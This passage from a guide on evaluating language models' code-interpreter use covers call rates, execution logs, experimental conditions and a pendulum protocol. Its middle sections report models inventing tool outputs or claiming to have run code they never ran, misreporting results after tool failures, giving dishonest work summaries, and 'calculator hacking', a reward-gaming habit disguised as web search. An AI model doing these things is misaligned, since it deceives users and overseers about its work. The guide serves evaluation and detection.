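|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correct answers only | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| 7B, calls penalised | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| 32B, correct answers only | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |
| 32B, calls penalised | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) |

Zeng and colleagues report that calls fell by 66.7% for the 7B model, from 5.1 to 1.7, and by 60.7% for the 32B model, from 2.8 to 1.1. They report average accuracy changes of −1.1% for the 7B model and +0.9% for the 32B model, although the 32B scores in the table imply a gain closer to 0.6 points. The largest loss, on the 2024 AIME, was little more than one problem out of 30. Most of the eliminated calls were therefore probably unnecessary for getting the final answer right.

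Training examples can also discourage tool calls. Qian and colleagues trained models on solutions that explained at each step whether a tool was needed. Tool use fell by 24%, and performance rose by more than 37%.

Training also affects what models use code for. In *R1-Code-Interpreter*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models on 107 reasoning and planning tasks and tested them on 37 others. Correct answers earned 1 point, and solutions that took more than six turns lost 0.1, so a few unnecessary calls weren't penalized. The 14B model improved from 44.1% to 72.4% on the test tasks. During reinforcement learning, it also began writing programs to check answers it already had.

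Li and colleagues noticed that DeepSeek-R1, which had learned to reason mainly in text, often checked its work wastefully. It would work through a long calculation in text before running code to confirm the result, and sometimes it then rechecked the program's output without code. They edited 30 solutions, adding a hint to use Python wherever a tedious calculation began and a hint to trust the output wherever needless rechecking began. A 32B model trained on these solutions, and later on its own best attempts, used 49% of its programs for checking. A model trained without the targeted hints used 68% for checking, or 82% according to another passage in the paper.

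The call rate doesn't distinguish between running code to get an answer and running it to check one. A model that calculates a pendulum's period in text and then confirms it with SciPy counts as having made a call, even though its answer came from the written calculation. Teaching a model to rely on its programs is also risky because a program can run without errors on the wrong input, as the pendulum program did. Li and colleagues tried to address this by discouraging models from checking Python's arithmetic, but not from checking the program's logic.

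### How wording changes the choice

Li and colleagues found that, before any of this training, adding one sentence to the start of DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought raised the share of its solutions that used code from 50% to 90% on 100 maths problems. The sentence was written as if the model had already decided to solve the problem with several Python calls.

The size of the numbers in a problem can also affect whether a model runs code. *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning* (Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on multiplying numbers of different lengths with OpenAI's code interpreter available. GPT-4o multiplied short numbers in text and long ones in code, and got both right. It made mistakes on medium-length numbers, where it often used text for products it could not reliably work out that way. It scored 84% overall. GPT-3.5, an older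 and weaker model, scored 100% because it switched to code at shorter lengths. GPT-4o also scored 100% when the prompt told it to use code.

The models in that study always followed instructions to use code or text, but using code did not always improve the results. On questions about dates, GPT-4o scored 88% when told to use text and 64% when told to use code. The wording of the prompt also affected the kind of program it wrote. In the Game of 24, the player combines given numbers to make 24. When simply told to answer in code, GPT-4o solved 5% of the puzzles, often because its program tried only a few combinations, much as written reasoning would. With a longer prompt from AutoGen, a framework for building agents, it solved 88%. These models are now old, and the exact figures will not carry over to current ones.

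Even one word added to a model's reasoning can affect how well it uses code. In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) made models reason for longer before writing code by adding "wait", "let" or "check" each time they were about to stop. Adding "let" twice raised Qwen3-8B's score on optimisation tasks from 20.0% to 23.2%, but lowered the smaller Qwen3-4B's maths score from 32.9% to 30.0%. The study measured accuracy rather than call rates, so it doesn't show whether the added words change how often models run code.

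The interpreter's description is also part of the prompt. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) cites earlier work that reduced redundant calls by rewriting an agent's instructions and tool descriptions together. A call rate therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt and tool description. Changing the description from "runs Python" to "use this for accurate calculations" may change the rate for the same model.

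### Stated preferences and actual calls

In the 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, six models rated their confidence in solving each problem with code and with text, then used the method they had rated higher. Their average score, adjusted for task difficulty, was 69.4, compared with 73.9 when they always used text and 77.2 when they always used code. GPT-4o was an exception and benefited from choosing its method.

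Wu and colleagues asked models whether they needed help with a question and separately recorded whether they called the tool when it was available. GPT-OSS-120B's calls largely matched what it had said about needing help, but GPT-5.5 sometimes called the tool after reporting that it needed no help. These calls don't necessarily contradict its reports, because a model may be able to answer a question and still benefit from checking. Asking a model whether it needs help therefore can't replace counting its calls.

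Wu and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would fail without a tool. These classifiers were generally more accurate than the model's own report. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* describes a similar classifier that, given one problem that needs a tool and one that does not, ranks them correctly more than 90% of the time. Using this classifier to control tool calls removed unnecessary calls without reducing accuracy on hard tasks.

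These results suggest that misjudging their abilities may not fully explain why models overuse tools. Cheng and colleagues found that in most cases where a model's tool use did not match its need, its internal signal of need was right but its decision to call the tool did not follow that signal. Their conclusion assumes that a model can use whatever a classifier can read from its activity, which may not be true. On either explanation, whether a model calls a tool depends on more than whether it needs help.

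Asking a model whether it needs a tool can also change whether it calls one. When Cheng and colleagues prompted models to assess their need for a tool before acting, the decision to call changed on up to nearly half of the problems. Testers comparing stated preferences with actual calls should therefore ask about the preferences in a separate session.

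## How to tell whether code was run

Counting a model's calls requires a record of them. A tester who controls the harness can look up which programs ran, but a person using a chat product may have only the reply. The available evidence, from strongest to weakest, is:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A harness with no interpreter | The model ran no code | What the model would do with an interpreter |
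| The execution log | Which programs ran and what they returned | Whether the answer came from that output |
| Tool calls shown in the interface | At least one call took place | Whether there were other, hidden calls |
| Indirect signs, such as surplus digits | One route is more likely than the other | Which route the model took |
| The model's own account | How the model describes its work | Whether any code ran |

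### What the harness can prove

If the harness connects no tools, the model can only write text, so the tester knows without reading the reply that no code ran. Any program output the model quotes is invented or remembered. This holds only if every tool that can calculate is disconnected, not just the code interpreter, because many search engines will evaluate an expression like 2π√(1/9.81).

When an interpreter is connected, the best evidence is the execution log, which is the harness's record of the code that ran and what it returned. The log has to record executions rather than requests, because a model can write a tool call that never runs. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and shopping tools. The harness ended a trial as soon as it found a final answer in the model's text, so when some models wrote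 a tool call and a final answer in the same reply, the call didn't run. This happened in 462 of the 469 trials in which a proprietary model obtained no tool output. The transcript of such a trial contains a tool call followed by a plausible result, although no tool ran.

In the main comparison, some models reported a tool's result without having run any tool. The share of trials where this happened ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B. These figures are lower bounds, because the automatic rule that counted the cases missed about a third of those that a language-model judge flagged. They also depend on the harness. For example, Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of trials in this harness, but in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls. All these models are now old, but a newer model could also make up results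 in any harness that lets it keep writing after its own tool call.

People who read only the answers can miss these cases. Gurram compared the verdicts of three human annotators with those of a program that checked each answer against the log and the tools' true outputs. The annotators and the program disagreed on 18 of 85 trials. In eight of those, the model ran no tool but described a result, which the annotators accepted. Scoring by matching words was worse, giving Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.4% on 306 trials where the log-based check gave it 5.6%.

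Even a genuine log entry doesn't prove that the model reported the output correctly. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) forced Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool and then returned an unusable result. The main analysis covered 688 questions about values that only the tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. With a typical set of instructions, 14.1% of replies either stated a value that the result did not support or blamed a restriction that did not exist. The rate was 45.3% when the status was "ok" but the value had been redacted, 8.1% when the result was empty, and zero when the result carried an error status.

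Python code can fail with or without an error message. If it crashes, the model will probably report the error. But a program that calculates a pendulum's period and never prints it finishes normally with an empty output, and a numerical routine may return `nan` ("not a number") without stopping. The model might then supply a period from memory or from a written calculation and present it as the program's result. A tester has to compare the number in the answer with the number in the log.

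Even if the two match, the model may have calculated the answer in writing and used the program only to check it. If 2.153 s appears in the model's visible reasoning before the first call, the model did not get that number from the code.

### Signs in the interface and the answer

Many chat products show a panel with the code that ran and its output. The panel is good evidence that code ran if the product's software generates it, but the model can also write a code block and a line labelled "Output" in an ordinary reply. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) cites four conversations in which an assistant presented invented output as the result of running code. Users noticed and challenged only some fabrications of this kind.

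The study also describes assistants that often answered questions about algebra or short pieces of code without saying how they got the answer. For easy questions the answers were probably right, so users had no reason to suspect that no program had run. Some users seemed to be testing the assistant with trivial arithmetic, which is an uninformative test because a model can do it with or without running code.

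Surplus digits are more useful. In Python, `10.9 - 10.11` prints 0.7900000000000009 because the computer stores both numbers in binary with tiny rounding errors. A person or a model subtracting in decimal would write 0.79. The extra digits suggest that code ran, but their absence is little evidence that it didn't, since models usually round a program's output before they answer. Library-style output such as `array([0.79])` is weaker evidence because models have seen so much of it in training. Response time is also hard to interpret, because a long chain of thought or a busy server can delay an answer just as a call to an interpreter does.

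If the reply includes the program, the reader can run it and compare the output with the reported result. The pendulum program from the first section prints a number that begins 2.1528747. If a model shows that program and reports 2.1528613, the program did not produce the reported number. A match is weaker evidence that the program was run, because the model might have got the value without running it. This check works only for programs that give the same output every time, so a simulation with random numbers needs a fixed seed.

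### Why the model's own account is weakest

A model can write "I ran this in Python" when no program has run. Its training text contains many such statements by people who had run their code. Claude 3.5 Haiku's claim to have used a calculator for a cosine, described earlier, was a small example.

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce published a larger set of examples in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. It tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 in more than 1,000 conversations, and in 71 of the transcripts the model claimed to have run code on its own laptop. These claims were certainly false, because the model had neither a laptop nor a code interpreter. Transluce was looking for false claims, so this rate is not an estimate of how often they occur in ordinary use.

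Asking a model afterwards how it got a number may not help. If the software has removed the earlier reasoning from the context, the model can only reconstruct a likely method from the answer. Even if the reasoning is still there, the model's account of arithmetic it did internally may be wrong, for the reasons given earlier.

A model's report of a tool call is more reliable when the tool's output is still in the context and the prompt asks a narrow question. Sethi and colleagues added a sentence telling the model to state the retrieval status as "OK" or "FAILED" before answering. Dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.87%, and when the model gave a status, it was accurate at least 99.7% of the time. But every model in that experiment had called a tool, so the experiment doesn't show whether a similar status line would stop a model from claiming a call it never made.

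False accounts of tool use also occur in newer models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, measured them in real ChatGPT conversations, using another model to grade each reply. The rate of "lying about tools", which covers misstated tool outputs and invented results, rose from 65.0 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 206.8 with GPT-5.4, or about one reply in 480. The rate could be much higher among replies that involve a calculation, since many conversations don't need a tool. Claude models appear to have improved on a related measure. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a consultancy's reading of Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 gave dishonest summaries of its coding work 4.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6.

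### Calculator hacking

A model can also run a calculation and present it as something else. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web, and named this "calculator hacking". In a December 2025 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Williams, Raymond and Carroll traced the behaviour to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of the tool. If any browser call earns a reward, adding two numbers is an easy way to get it. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes the behaviour as a learned habit.

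The behaviour continued after GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) adds it to the deception tests under the name "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". Williams and colleagues found 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 and 35.2 with GPT-5.4. Before looking at GPT-5.4's real conversations, they had forecast 1.7 by having the model continue conversations from an earlier deployment. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Tests of how a model uses its tools should therefore copy the real tool set-up as closely as possible.

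Because of calculator hacking, switching off the code interpreter may not be enough to create a no-tools condition in a physics test. If the browser stays on, the model may still use it as a calculator. If it does, a log that records only Python will show no calls, and the tester will wrongly record the answer as a written calculation.

### Why chat products make attribution hard

A chat product may hide tool calls. When a model such as OpenAI's o3 runs Python during its reasoning, a user or outside researcher who sees only a summary may not learn that a program ran. Sheahan and Carroll hid the chain of thought from the model that graded replies but left the tool calls visible, and the average error in predicting rates of misbehaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. They did not test hiding the tool calls as well, though many chat users can see neither.

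The product may also switch models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a test of long tasks in which Claude Fable 5 flagged some science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and handed them to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The response did not mention the switch, but a separate log event recorded it. To avoid crediting one model with the other's work, the evaluators used that log to report separate results for tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone.

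United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* shows how little a user can conclude without such records. Its author asked GPT-5 to solve 10.9 = x + 10.11 in two modes of Microsoft 365. It answered 0.79 in Web mode and displayed Python code that used SymPy, but in Work mode it answered −0.21 and showed no method. The author suggests that Work mode sent the question to a less capable model, while Web mode chose one that could run code.

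This explanation is plausible, but the author had no way to check it. The same model might have answered both times, with an interpreter available in only one mode, or both modes might have had an interpreter that the model used in only one of them. With one reply from each mode, the difference could also be due to chance.

The wrong answer is exactly 1 less than the right one, which could come from treating 10.11 as larger than 10.9 because 11 is larger than 9. Python would not make that mistake, so Work mode probably did not run a program on the equation as written. But the error doesn't identify the model that wrote the reply.

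In a follow-up outside Microsoft 365, the author chose the models directly. GPT-5 answered 0.79. The author then switched the same conversation to GPT-4o, which answered −0.21, and back to GPT-5, which also answered −0.21, probably influenced by the wrong answer already in the conversation. GPT-5 can therefore give either answer, so the result in Work mode doesn't require a hidden switch to a weaker model.

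### Matching claims to the log

Testers who control the harness can measure how reliable a model's statements about running code are. They need the full reply and the execution log for every trial, and the log must cover every tool that can calculate.

1. Mark each statement in the reply that claims a program ran, such as "Python gives 2.153 s" or a block labelled as output. Displaying code, or saying that the user could run it, does not count.
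2. Look for a log entry that matches each claim. The program must have finished before the model made the claim, and it must have done the calculation described.
3. Compare any number in the claim with the logged output, allowing for rounding and changes of unit. If the program ran but the numbers differ, record a misreported output as well.
4. Put the trial in one of four groups: the model ran code and said so, ran code and did not say so, did not run code but claimed to, or did neither. One claim with no matching entry puts a trial in the third group even if other programs ran, because the run that the model described never happened.

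Checking only the numbers in an answer is not enough to tell whether code was run. *PEN-STACK* (2026), a set of tools for models that design genomes, includes an audit that traces every number in a model's plan to a tool result. A plan written in prose with no tool calls passes, because it contains no untraceable number. The claim "I confirmed this numerically" at the end of a physics answer would pass for the same reason, even if the model ran no code.

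Number matching can also raise false alarms. Gurram tested a monitor that blocked any answer containing a number absent from the tool outputs. With GPT-4o mini, only 24% of the 62 answers the monitor blocked this way were graded wrong, compared with more than half of the model's answers overall. One reason was that the monitor counted list numbering and parts of dates as results. In physics, the audit also has to ignore the numbers given in the problem.

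The counts for 100 trials might look like this (the figures are invented):

| | Claimed to run code | Made no such claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code ran | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| No code ran | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

This model disclosed running code in 75% of the trials where it did so, and falsely claimed to have run code in 10% of the trials where it ran nothing. Its claims to have run code were true in 30 of 36 trials (83%), and it had also run code in 10 of the 64 trials (16%) where it made no such claim.

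The 83% applies only at this call rate. If the model ran code on 4 problems instead of 40, but disclosed runs and made false claims at the same rates, it would make about 3 true claims and 10 false ones, so fewer than one claim in four would be true. In the no-tools condition, every claim is false and the top row of the table must be empty. An entry there means a tool was still connected or the tester misread the log.

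## Setting up the test: tool access, prompts and fresh sessions

The simplest way to test code execution is to run the same problems twice, once with a code interpreter and once without. Besides letting the model run programs, connecting an interpreter adds a tool description to the prompt, can lead the model to plan its solution as code, and gives it extra turns in which to revise its answer. Any of these could change the score, so explaining a difference between the two runs requires more than two conditions.

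### Six conditions

| Condition | Set-up | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| No tools | The harness connects no tool | How well the model calculates in text |
| Use forbidden | The harness connects an interpreter, and the prompt tells the model not to use it | Whether the model obeys, and whether knowing about the tool changes its written work |
| Tools offered | The harness connects an interpreter, and the model decides | How well the model does in ordinary use, and how often it runs code |
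| Tools required | The model must run code before it answers | How well the model does when it always uses code |
| Code not run | The harness connects no tool, and the model writes a program and works through it in text | Whether planning in code helps when no computer runs the program |
| Irrelevant tool | The harness connects a tool that cannot calculate | Whether a tool description changes the answers by itself |

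The main result is the score with an interpreter offered minus the score with no tools. Testing the model with an irrelevant tool helps to separate the effect of running code from the effect of the extra prompt text. Suppose a model scores 60% with no tools, 57% with an irrelevant tool and 75% with an interpreter. Offering the interpreter raised the score by 15 points overall, but the extra prompt text lowered it by 3, so being able to run code raised it by about 18.

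That text probably has some effect. When a developer connects a tool to a Claude model, Anthropic's software uses the tool's definition to build a system prompt (instructions that precede the user's message). Anthropic's *Define tools* describes this prompt as "designed to instruct the model to use the specified tool(s)". *Tool choice* (Albert, 2024), a tutorial that now uses Claude Haiku 5.5, gives an example of what can happen. The model had a calculator, and a user told it that they owned four cats and had just adopted two more. In its reasoning, the model noted that it could simply answer, then wrote: "The tool exists; using it is fine." It called the calculator to add 4 and 2.

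A suitable irrelevant tool takes and returns text, as an interpreter does, but doesn't help with physics, such as a tool that translates a word into Welsh. Its description should be about as long as the interpreter's. The two tools will never match perfectly, because mentioning Python in the interpreter's description may itself steer the model toward code.

The code-not-run condition is the simulated-code condition described earlier. Tong and colleagues kept its prompt close to the prose prompt, adding only the instruction to write a program and simulate it. They also ran the saved programs afterwards, and a tester can do the same to get an executed-code score from the same trial.

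A tester who can run only three conditions should choose "no tools", "irrelevant tool" and "tools offered", because the problem text can be identical in all three. Each of the other conditions needs an extra sentence of instructions.

### Why forbidding code differs from removing it

A tester can keep a model from running code by leaving the interpreter out of the request, or by listing it and either blocking calls with a setting or asking the model not to use it. Only the first method gives a clean no-tools condition.

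Instructions are the weakest method. A model may ignore them, and a badly worded instruction can also discourage arithmetic in text. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PhySense*, tested seven models on 380 physics problems that an expert can solve quickly with a principle such as symmetry or dimensional analysis. For one set of trials they added a request to solve the problem "symbolically without performing numerical computations" and to try to avoid complex calculation, including integrals and derivatives. They wanted to see whether models would turn to principles if told not to compute. These are the results for three of the reasoning models:

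| Model | Accuracy, plain prompt → no computation | Tokens per problem, plain prompt → no computation |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 35.3% → 32.4% | 7,988 → 6,406 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Thinking) | 28.4% → 24.7% | 17,550 → 17,879 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 8.9% → 10.0% | 8,085 → 7,665 |

The request not to do computation made o4-mini write 20% fewer tokens, but Claude wrote 2% more. These counts give little sign that the models stopped calculating, though they don't show how much of the text was arithmetic. The models could not have fully obeyed the request on questions with a numerical answer, because the standard prompt for those questions also told them to convert fractions, π and √2 to decimals and calculate the final value.

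The changes in overall accuracy are small. For o4-mini, 2.9 points is 11 problems out of 380. Accuracy on individual topics changed more, in both directions. On dimensional analysis with irrelevant extra terms, o4-mini fell from 16 correct answers out of 20 to 10, while DeepSeek R1 rose from 9 to 14 on infinite resistor networks. With only 20 problems per topic and so many topics, some changes of this size could be chance.

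None of the three prompts in the study involved a code interpreter, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model loses access to one. It is still a reason to avoid the instruction "Do not compute", which restricts the written calculation that the no-tools condition should measure. For the use-forbidden condition, a better instruction is "Do not run any code. You may do any arithmetic you need in your reply."

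Settings that block calls are more reliable than instructions, but they may leave the tool's description in the prompt. According to Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API*, a model in NONE mode behaves as it would if the request contained no functions. OpenAI says, slightly less definitely, that its "none" setting imitates a request without functions. Anthropic also has a "none" setting, but according to its documentation, tool definitions stay in the prompt cache, a store of already processed text, when the setting changes, which suggests that the model still receives them. A model that reads about a Python tool it cannot call might write a program and then invent the output.

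To check whether a blocked tool's description still reaches the model, the tester sends the same short message twice, first with no tool in the request and then with the tool listed but blocked, and compares the input token counts that the provider reports. If the second count is higher, the description probably still reaches the model.

### Forcing a model to run code

For the tools-required condition, most providers have a setting that forces the model to call a tool, but not all newer Claude models accept it. Albert reports that it works on Haiku 5.5, while Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 reject the request. For those three, the tester has to let the model choose whether to call a tool and add an instruction that names the tool.

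Forcing a tool call can also change how the model reasons. Anthropic explains that its software forces a call by starting the model's reply for it, so the model writes no explanation first, even if the prompt asks for one. In Albert's example runs, Haiku 5.5 wrote 73 tokens of reasoning before it chose the calculator, but none when another tool was forced. The input was also 131 tokens longer with the forced call, although the message and the tools were the same. On a physics problem, a forced call might make a model write a program before it has worked out which law applies. A lower score could then come from the lack of planning rather than from the use of Python.

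For this reason, instructing the model to use the tool is usually better than forcing it to, even where forcing works. With an instruction such as "Run at least one Python program before you answer", the model can still derive a formula first. Some models will answer easy problems without running a program. The tester should keep those trials in the tools-required group and report how many there were, because dropping them would leave that group with harder problems than the other groups.

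If the tester forces tool calls, the harness should force only the first one and then let the model choose whether to make more. Otherwise the model has to call a tool at every turn and can never give a final answer. The tester should also check the log for programs that don't calculate anything, such as one that prints "hello", because these still count as tool calls.

### What a fresh session has to reset

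Each trial needs its own session, because anything left over from an earlier trial can carry information into the next. These leaks have four main sources.

**Earlier solutions.** Suppose a model solves a problem about a pendulum released at 60 degrees, then gets the same problem at 50 degrees in the same conversation. The elliptic integral is already in the conversation, so the model only has to change the angle. The second trial no longer tests whether the model would have used the small-angle formula.

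Many chat products save facts about a user and add them to later conversations, so opening a new chat doesn't remove them. A saved note that the user likes answers checked in Python will make the model run code more often. A note that the user is studying large pendulum swings gives away the difficult part of the problem.

**Custom instructions** are standing requests that the user types into the settings, such as "be brief" or "always show code". "Be brief" can especially hurt written calculation, because a model that writes fewer intermediate steps has to do more of the arithmetic at once. A temporary chat may leave out saved memories but still apply custom instructions, so the tester should switch off both.

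Variables, functions and files can survive in the interpreter from one trial to the next. A function called `period` left in memory would let the next trial get its answer in one line, and a file of earlier results might contain the answer itself. Anthropic added persistent interpreter state in version 20260120 of its code execution tool, so upgrading the tool in the middle of a test could change what carries over. OpenAI's automatic mode creates a new container or reuses an active one from an earlier call in the model's context, according to a description quoted in *Responses API*, a post on the company's developer forum. Installed software can last longer. In one of Anthropic's products, a package that Claude has installed into an environment stays available in every session and project that uses that environment.

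Most of these problems disappear if the tester uses the programming interface, where the model normally receives only what the harness sends, and creates a new container for every trial. The reset is still worth testing. In one session, the tester stores a variable such as `marker = 7391`, saves a small file and tells the model an invented fact about the user. In the next, the tester runs a short program to look for the variable and the file, then asks the model for the fact. If any of them turns up, the second session wasn't fresh.

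### Why "now do it by hand" is not a no-tools trial

The calculations with and without code need separate sessions. If the model solves a problem with code and is then asked in the same conversation to do it by hand, the answer is already in the context. For example, if SciPy has returned 2.1529 s for the 60-degree pendulum, the model can add terms to the series until it reaches that value, or make a mistake in the fourth power of the angle and write 2.1529 anyway.

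The program also contains the correct physics (the elliptic integral and the right value of k), so the model no longer has to recognize that the small-angle formula fails. Wrong answers carry over as easily as right ones. For example, GPT-5 repeated the −0.21 that GPT-4o had given earlier in the conversation.

The written calculation and the one done with code need separate sessions, even when the written one comes first. In a shared session, the later program may only confirm the written result, and the model may write the program to match a wrong formula it has already used.

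### What to hold equal and what to record

| Setting | What to do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Use a dated version if there is one | The provider may switch a general name to a newer model during the test |
| Prompt | Keep the problem text identical, and save the system prompt and tool descriptions | A small change in wording can alter the call rate |
| Reasoning effort | Use one level throughout | A higher level allows more written calculation |
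| Tokens and time | Set the same generous limits, and count the trials that reach them | A reply that runs out of space looks like a wrong answer |
| Number of calls | Set a maximum and record the actual number | Many calls allow many attempts |
| Libraries | List them with their versions | Without SciPy, the model has to program the integral itself |
| Network access | Switch it off | The model may find an online calculator or a published solution |
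| Order | Shuffle all the trials together | A busy server or a silent update may affect only one condition |

Settings like these can affect scores more than the interpreter does. *TIDE-Bench* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with and without tools on the same questions, including 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The small model Qwen3-4B scored 94% on those problems without tools and 92% with them. In an earlier run to screen the questions, also without tools, it had scored 49% on the same 500 problems. The 45-point gap between the two runs without tools probably came from the reasoning mode, the token limit or the marking. A tester who compared the screening run with the tools run would have credited Python with a gain of 43 points.

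Equal token limits can be unfair. On two of the three mathematics sets in *TIDE-Bench*, models used fewer tokens on average when they had tools, because a short program and its output replaced a long written calculation. A tight limit would therefore cut off more no-tools trials. The best solution is to set the limit so high that few trials reach it in any condition. Recording the tokens used also lets the tester report whether code gave the same accuracy with less text.

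The test setup also includes the interpreter's libraries, internet access and memory. Tong and colleagues gave their interpreter SciPy, NumPy, pandas, PuLP and PyTorch. Anthropic's code execution tool has no internet access, and the model can use only preinstalled libraries. OpenAI offers containers with 1, 4, 16 or 64 GB of memory, and a large simulation might fail in the smallest.

OpenAI's reasoning models return items that hold their reasoning along with each tool call, and OpenAI requires the harness to send these items back with the tool's output. If the harness loses them, the model continues without its earlier reasoning, which would put only the conditions with tools at a disadvantage.

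### How extra turns can raise a score

A model that calls a tool gets at least one more turn than a model that answers directly. It can use that turn to correct a wrong sign or a forgotten unit conversion, even if the program's output is unrelated to the mistake.

Suppose a model answers a share p of problems correctly on its first attempt. When it looks again, it corrects a share c of its wrong answers and spoils a share d of its right ones. Its score changes by

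(1 − p)c − pd

If a model gets 70% of the problems right at first (p), then on a second attempt corrects one third of its wrong answers (c) and spoils 2% of its right ones (d), its score rises by 8.6 points without any code. If it spoils 15% of its right answers instead, the score falls by half a point. These figures are invented, and the real values will vary with the model and the problems.

To measure how much a second look helps, the tester can add a second turn to every trial in every condition, with the message "Check your working and give your final answer", and compare the marks before and after it. If most of the gain from tools also appears in the no-tools condition after the extra turn, little of that gain comes from the interpreter itself.

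This control doesn't make the conditions fully equal, and it shouldn't, because error messages are part of what an interpreter provides. Error messages indicate that something is wrong and often where, which a general request to check does not. But unlimited calls also let the model try five methods and keep the most common answer, and a no-tools model might gain from five attempts too. Testers should therefore set a maximum number of calls and report how many the model used.

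### Choosing the problems

Changing the numbers in a problem is the easiest way to keep a model from relying on a remembered answer. A model's training text may well include a pendulum 1 m long released at 60 degrees, but probably not one 1.37 m long released at 38 degrees. The model can still remember the method, though. Xu and colleagues had physicists write entirely new questions, which takes longer but also tests whether the model can work out what to do.

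The set should contain some problems that are easy by hand and some that need numerical methods. A circuit from *PhySense* can supply both. It is a 5 × 5 grid of points joined by equal resistors, with one corner at zero volts, the opposite corner at V and a third corner at V/2. A physicist can see from symmetry, without calculating, that the centre must be at V/2. The point diagonally next to the zero-volt corner is at about 0.3298V, which symmetry doesn't give. Finding it directly means solving equations for 22 unknown voltages, which is quick for a computer but slow by hand. Asking for the centre voltage also shows whether an interpreter changes a model's method, since a model with Python might solve all 22 equations instead of using symmetry.

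The overall gain from code execution depends on the mix of problems in the test. Suppose code adds 1 point on easy problems and 40 points on numerical ones. If a fifth of the problems are numerical, the overall gain is 8.8 points. If four fifths are, it is 32.2 points. A report should therefore give the gain for each type of problem.

The tester should sort the problems by the calculation they require before running any model. Li, Song and colleagues cut down their larger sets by keeping the 500 questions that were hardest for Qwen3-4B without tools. This saves money, because tools cannot improve the score on a problem that every model already solves. But it favours problems on which the model happened to do badly, just as the sorting by Zeng and colleagues favoured problems on which a model happened to do well. The tester should therefore use new runs without tools for the comparison.

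Each problem should also state its constants. Using 9.8 m/s² for g where the answer key uses 9.81 changes a pendulum's period by 0.05%. This doesn't matter if the marker allows a 1% error, but a 0.01% tolerance would fail a correct solution.

The tolerance determines which mistakes are marked wrong. Xu and colleagues accept numerical answers within 5%, which suits questions about principles but is too loose for a pendulum. The small-angle formula stays within 5% of the true period up to a starting angle of about 51 degrees, so a model could ignore the size of the swing and still get full marks. Passing k instead of k² to SciPy's `ellipk` gives an error of only 0.9% at 4 degrees, so that mistake would also pass. A tolerance of 0.1% catches both mistakes, provided the prompt asks for enough digits. For one of the pendulums below, the correct period of 1.7624 s rounds to 1.76 s at three figures,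 which is 0.14% too short and would fail.

### A protocol for the pendulum

This test uses one kind of problem, so its results apply to pendulums and perhaps to similar calculations. A claim about physics in general would need many kinds. Every trial uses the same text, with new values for L and A:

```text
A small, heavy bob hangs from a light, rigid rod of length L metres
and swings without friction. You release it from rest at A degrees
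from the vertical. Take g = 9.81 m/s². Find the period, which is the
time for one full swing out and back. Show the main steps of your
working. On the last line, give the period in seconds to five
significant figures.
```

The rod is rigid because a string would go slack after a release from above 90 degrees. The angles fall into three bands, chosen so that each needs a better method than the one before to come within 0.1%:

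| Starting angle | Simplest method that passes | Example | Correct period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–6° | Small-angle formula | 0.83 m, 4° | 1.8282 s |
| 20–40° | Series in θ₀, one correction | 1.37 m, 38° | 2.4143 s |
| 80–120° | Elliptic integral or a longer series | 0.46 m, 110° | 1.7624 s |

In the last example, the small-angle formula gives 1.361 s, and the series with two corrections gives 1.740 s, still 1.3% too short.

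1. **Make the problems.** Generate 20 for each band, with random whole-degree angles and random lengths between 0.30 and 2.50 m. Calculate each period with SciPy and again with Gauss's averaging method, and keep the answers where the model's interpreter cannot read them.
2. **Fix the settings.** Choose the model version, reasoning effort and token limit. Give the interpreter Python with NumPy and SciPy, no network access, and a maximum of ten calls and five minutes per trial.
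3. **Write the conditions.** Send the text above unchanged for no tools, irrelevant tool and tools offered. For the other three, add one of these instructions:
   - *Use forbidden:* "Do not run any code. You may do any arithmetic you need in your reply."
   - *Tools required:* "Run at least one Python program before you answer."
   - *Code not run:* "Write a Python program for this problem, then work through it yourself in text and report the result."
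4. **Try it out.** Run five spare problems in every condition. Check that nothing carries over between sessions, that the log is empty when no tool is connected, and that the irrelevant tool adds about as many input tokens as the interpreter does.
5. **Shuffle the trials.** With 60 problems, six conditions and three repeats, there are 1,080. The three-condition version has 540. Put them all in one list, shuffle it and save the random seed.
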